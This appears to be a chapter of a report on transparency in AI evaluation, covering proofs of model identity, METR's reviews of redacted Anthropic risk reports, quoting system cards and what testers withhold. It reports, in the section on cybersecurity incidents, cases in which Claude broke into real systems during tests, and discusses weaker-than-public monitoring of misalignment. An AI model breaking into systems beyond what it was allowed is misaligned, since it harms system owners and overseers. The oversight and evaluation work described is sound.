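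The prototype isn't ready for this. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, enough for a short question but far too little for an agent. It works only with models that activate part of their network for each token. It also covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always gives the same answer to the same prompt, whereas commercial services often add randomness. A proof about the weights also doesn't cover the filters around them.

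The system card also has to include the fingerprint. Otherwise, a tester can show only that the model hasn't changed since an earlier test, not that it is the model the card describes. A contract could allow an evaluator to publish the fingerprint of the version it tested before release, which would reveal no secrets.

Developers also have reason to want proof of which model version is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that this kind of proof received considerable attention from participants. It calls such proof feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since it would help a company detect an insider who had tampered with its model.

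### METR reads Anthropic's risk reports

To find out what a developer left out of a document, someone has to read the confidential version, because even a perfect proof of identity can't reveal what is missing. Anthropic has repeatedly let METR do this with the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave two grounds for removing text from the public version. The text might directly help people misuse the model, or it might reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree the public benefit didn't justify. Anthropic weighs that benefit itself, but it asks everyone who reviews the full text, inside or outside the company, whether the redactions are appropriate. This check is useful because only someone who has read a removed passage can argue that the public should see it.

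For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the redactions. METR also sent the company written questions and interviewed employees. One line of questioning helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood how some of its training might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. But METR had to assume good faith on many points and acknowledged that a developer determined to mislead it could have done so.

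The review of the Opus 4.6 report followed in March 2026. METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk*, 2026). METR (2026) published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how its reviews differed. It did much the same in May for a section of Anthropic's next report, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text as the updated review anticipated. Publishing both reviews lets readers follow a disagreement that a final draft alone would not show.

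### Withheld examples in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its case on misalignment with eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. METR reviewed this section using only the internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic was then promising evaluators. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

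Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

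After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. METR could warn readers, but without the examples, readers couldn't judge how much weaker the monitoring was.

Jurkovic and colleagues could compare the public version only with Anthropic's internal account. If Anthropic had overlooked something in that account, METR would have overlooked it too.

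The right to request underlying records is more useful than the right to read an unredacted report, as Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents shows. On 30 July, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others of similar severity. A reviewer who had checked the July account against Anthropic's internal summary would have found nothing wrong, whereas preparing the records for an outsider exposed the mistake.

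### A factor just below two

METR's next review examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time METR had extensive non-public data as well as the private report. The terms were also better, because although Anthropic could redact non-public information, METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

The public report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

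The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so a fact-checker could have passed it, but it left out Anthropic's doubt about whether the figure was above or below two. That doubt matters to anyone deciding how soon to worry. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low.

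Readers have to take much of this on trust. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR acknowledging that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. The redacted material included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which a sceptic would most want to read.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside verdicts are a poor substitute for public evidence about AI risk. Companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, Cotra writes, and the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The argument seems right. People can accept an inspector's word that a lift is safe because engineers agree on how to inspect lifts. When experts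 still disagree about the method, other experts need to see the evidence behind a verdict so that they can correct it.

Anthropic's terms now depend on the reviewer. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of reviewer. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. METR is in the highest and can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

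### Quoting a system card

Copyright protects the wording of a system card but not the facts in it. Anyone may report that a developer claims a 98% refusal rate, or put the figure in a table beside their own. American fair use and European quotation rules generally also allow quoting short passages for criticism. Abraham and Bucknall relied heavily on quotation. Their evidence has more than 270 entries, and each score links to a source, the date they read it and the exact words.

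Republishing a whole system card is riskier, and a link isn't always enough, because the developer can revise the page or take it down. Abraham and Bucknall used the Internet Archive to reconstruct versions of some providers' documents from up to a year earlier. Developers could solve the problem by licensing their system cards for free redistribution, which would cost them almost nothing.

The EU's quotation rule covers only works that are already lawfully public, so it doesn't extend to confidential documents. American fair use can extend to unpublished writing, but it is a defence to a copyright claim and doesn't excuse breaking an NDA. An evaluator who wants to quote a confidential report needs that right in the contract.

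The transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice includes a confidential Model Documentation Form. Developers who sign that chapter use the form to record details such as a model's architecture, training process and energy use. Some entries are for regulators, who must request them and give a reason, and others are for companies that build on the model. Recipients must respect the information's confidentiality. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of it, but independent researchers have no right to it.

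The form also includes a request for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash if the developer distributes the files, or a web address if it offers a service. A recipient could use the hash to check a downloaded copy, but the address shows only where the service is, so for proprietary models the form does not fill the gap that Abraham and Bucknall found.

### Who may train on the transcripts

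American copyright may not cover a model's answers or its weights, because no human wrote them. OpenAI may therefore have few rights in the answers to assign to its customers. A researcher who posts 5,000 transcripts probably can't use copyright to stop a company from training on the model's answers, whatever licence the researcher attaches.

The competing-use clause still binds the researcher, and few terms make clear whether it covers posting transcripts as evidence. A worried researcher can share the full set of transcripts on request, under an agreement that forbids training on it. That slows down anyone who wants to check the work, and some people who only want to read a few answers won't bother to ask.

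Developers have less to lose commercially than their terms suggest. Dario Amodei wrote that distillation is generally "not a major threat to us commercially", in a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He justified Anthropic's efforts against it on grounds of national security and safety. Those are reasons to stop the collection of answers on an industrial scale. A developer could do that and still make exceptions for transcripts that support a published test and for small models trained only to grade answers.

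### What a tester should hold back

The Canadian government department ISED, home of the country's AI safety institute, recommends openness by default with deliberate exceptions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* separates the public from trusted bodies such as governments, and both from the developer, which may need full details of a weakness in order to fix it. For the refusal test, that advice might lead to something like this:

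| Material | Public | Vetted evaluators and governments | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, method and margin of error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous answers | A description or harmless examples | Where they need them | Yes |
| Working jailbreaks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Personal data | No | Only if essential | Only if essential to a repair |
| Questions for future tests | A sample | Under an agreement | No |

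Dangerous content is the clearest case for withholding test material, and it can appear in the questions as well as the answers. ISED suggests publishing how the evaluators built and validated the questions, perhaps with invented examples.

Personal data can enter a test through prompts taken from real conversations, or when a model repeats somebody's address from its training data. Deleting names may not be enough, because other details can identify a person. In refusal tests, testers can usually avoid the problem by using invented people. Testers studying whether a model leaks personal data have to work with real people's data, so they should publish counts and descriptions instead of the leaked text.

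Publication can also spoil a test by letting its questions into the training data of later models. Some evaluators add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps reveal whether a model has trained on the file but doesn't prevent it from doing so. ISED recommends keeping part of the test private and comparing scores on the private and public parts. The private part has to be large because a developer can use the published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training, but how large is still disputed.

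If a test is secret, nobody can check the evaluator. A developer that scores badly can complain that the questions were ambiguous, and readers can't tell whether it is right. An evaluator could publish a random sample of perhaps 100 questions and let a second organisation inspect the rest. It could also publish a hash of the full set before testing, so that it can later prove it didn't change the questions after seeing the scores. When it retires a set of questions, it can usually release those that aren't dangerous.

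### What a test report should contain

Several groups have published advice on reporting tests. STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a standard for developers' own model reports and began with chemical and biological tests. It includes a three-page template and is meant to give outsiders enough detail to judge how rigorous a test was. EvalCards, from Ruchira Dhar and colleagues the same year, are short disclosure cards for evaluations of language models in general. ISED's advice is less of a checklist, but it covers every kind of evaluator and goes into more depth on what to withhold and from whom.

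STREAM is the natural choice for tests of a dangerous biological ability because it was written for that purpose. ISED would be more useful to an independent researcher reporting a refusal rate. Evaluators who follow it should name the version and settings they tested, explain how they scored the answers, and disclose any relationship with the developer. If another model did the scoring, they should report how far people checked its work, since an automated judge may consistently mistake a vague answer for a refusal.

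ISED also wants almost every result to come with a confidence interval. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right would probably score between 74% and 89% on similar questions, so a rival that gets 87 right may not be better. Developers' system cards would be easier to check if they also included confidence intervals for almost every result.

Careful reporting can't make up for poor contract terms. An evaluator who follows ISED's advice to specify the version can only repeat the name the provider supplies. An evaluator whose contract makes its own terms confidential, as OpenAI's broader supplier wording does, may need permission to disclose a conflict of interest. A contract could avoid this by naming a reporting standard and allowing the evaluator to publish everything the standard requires.
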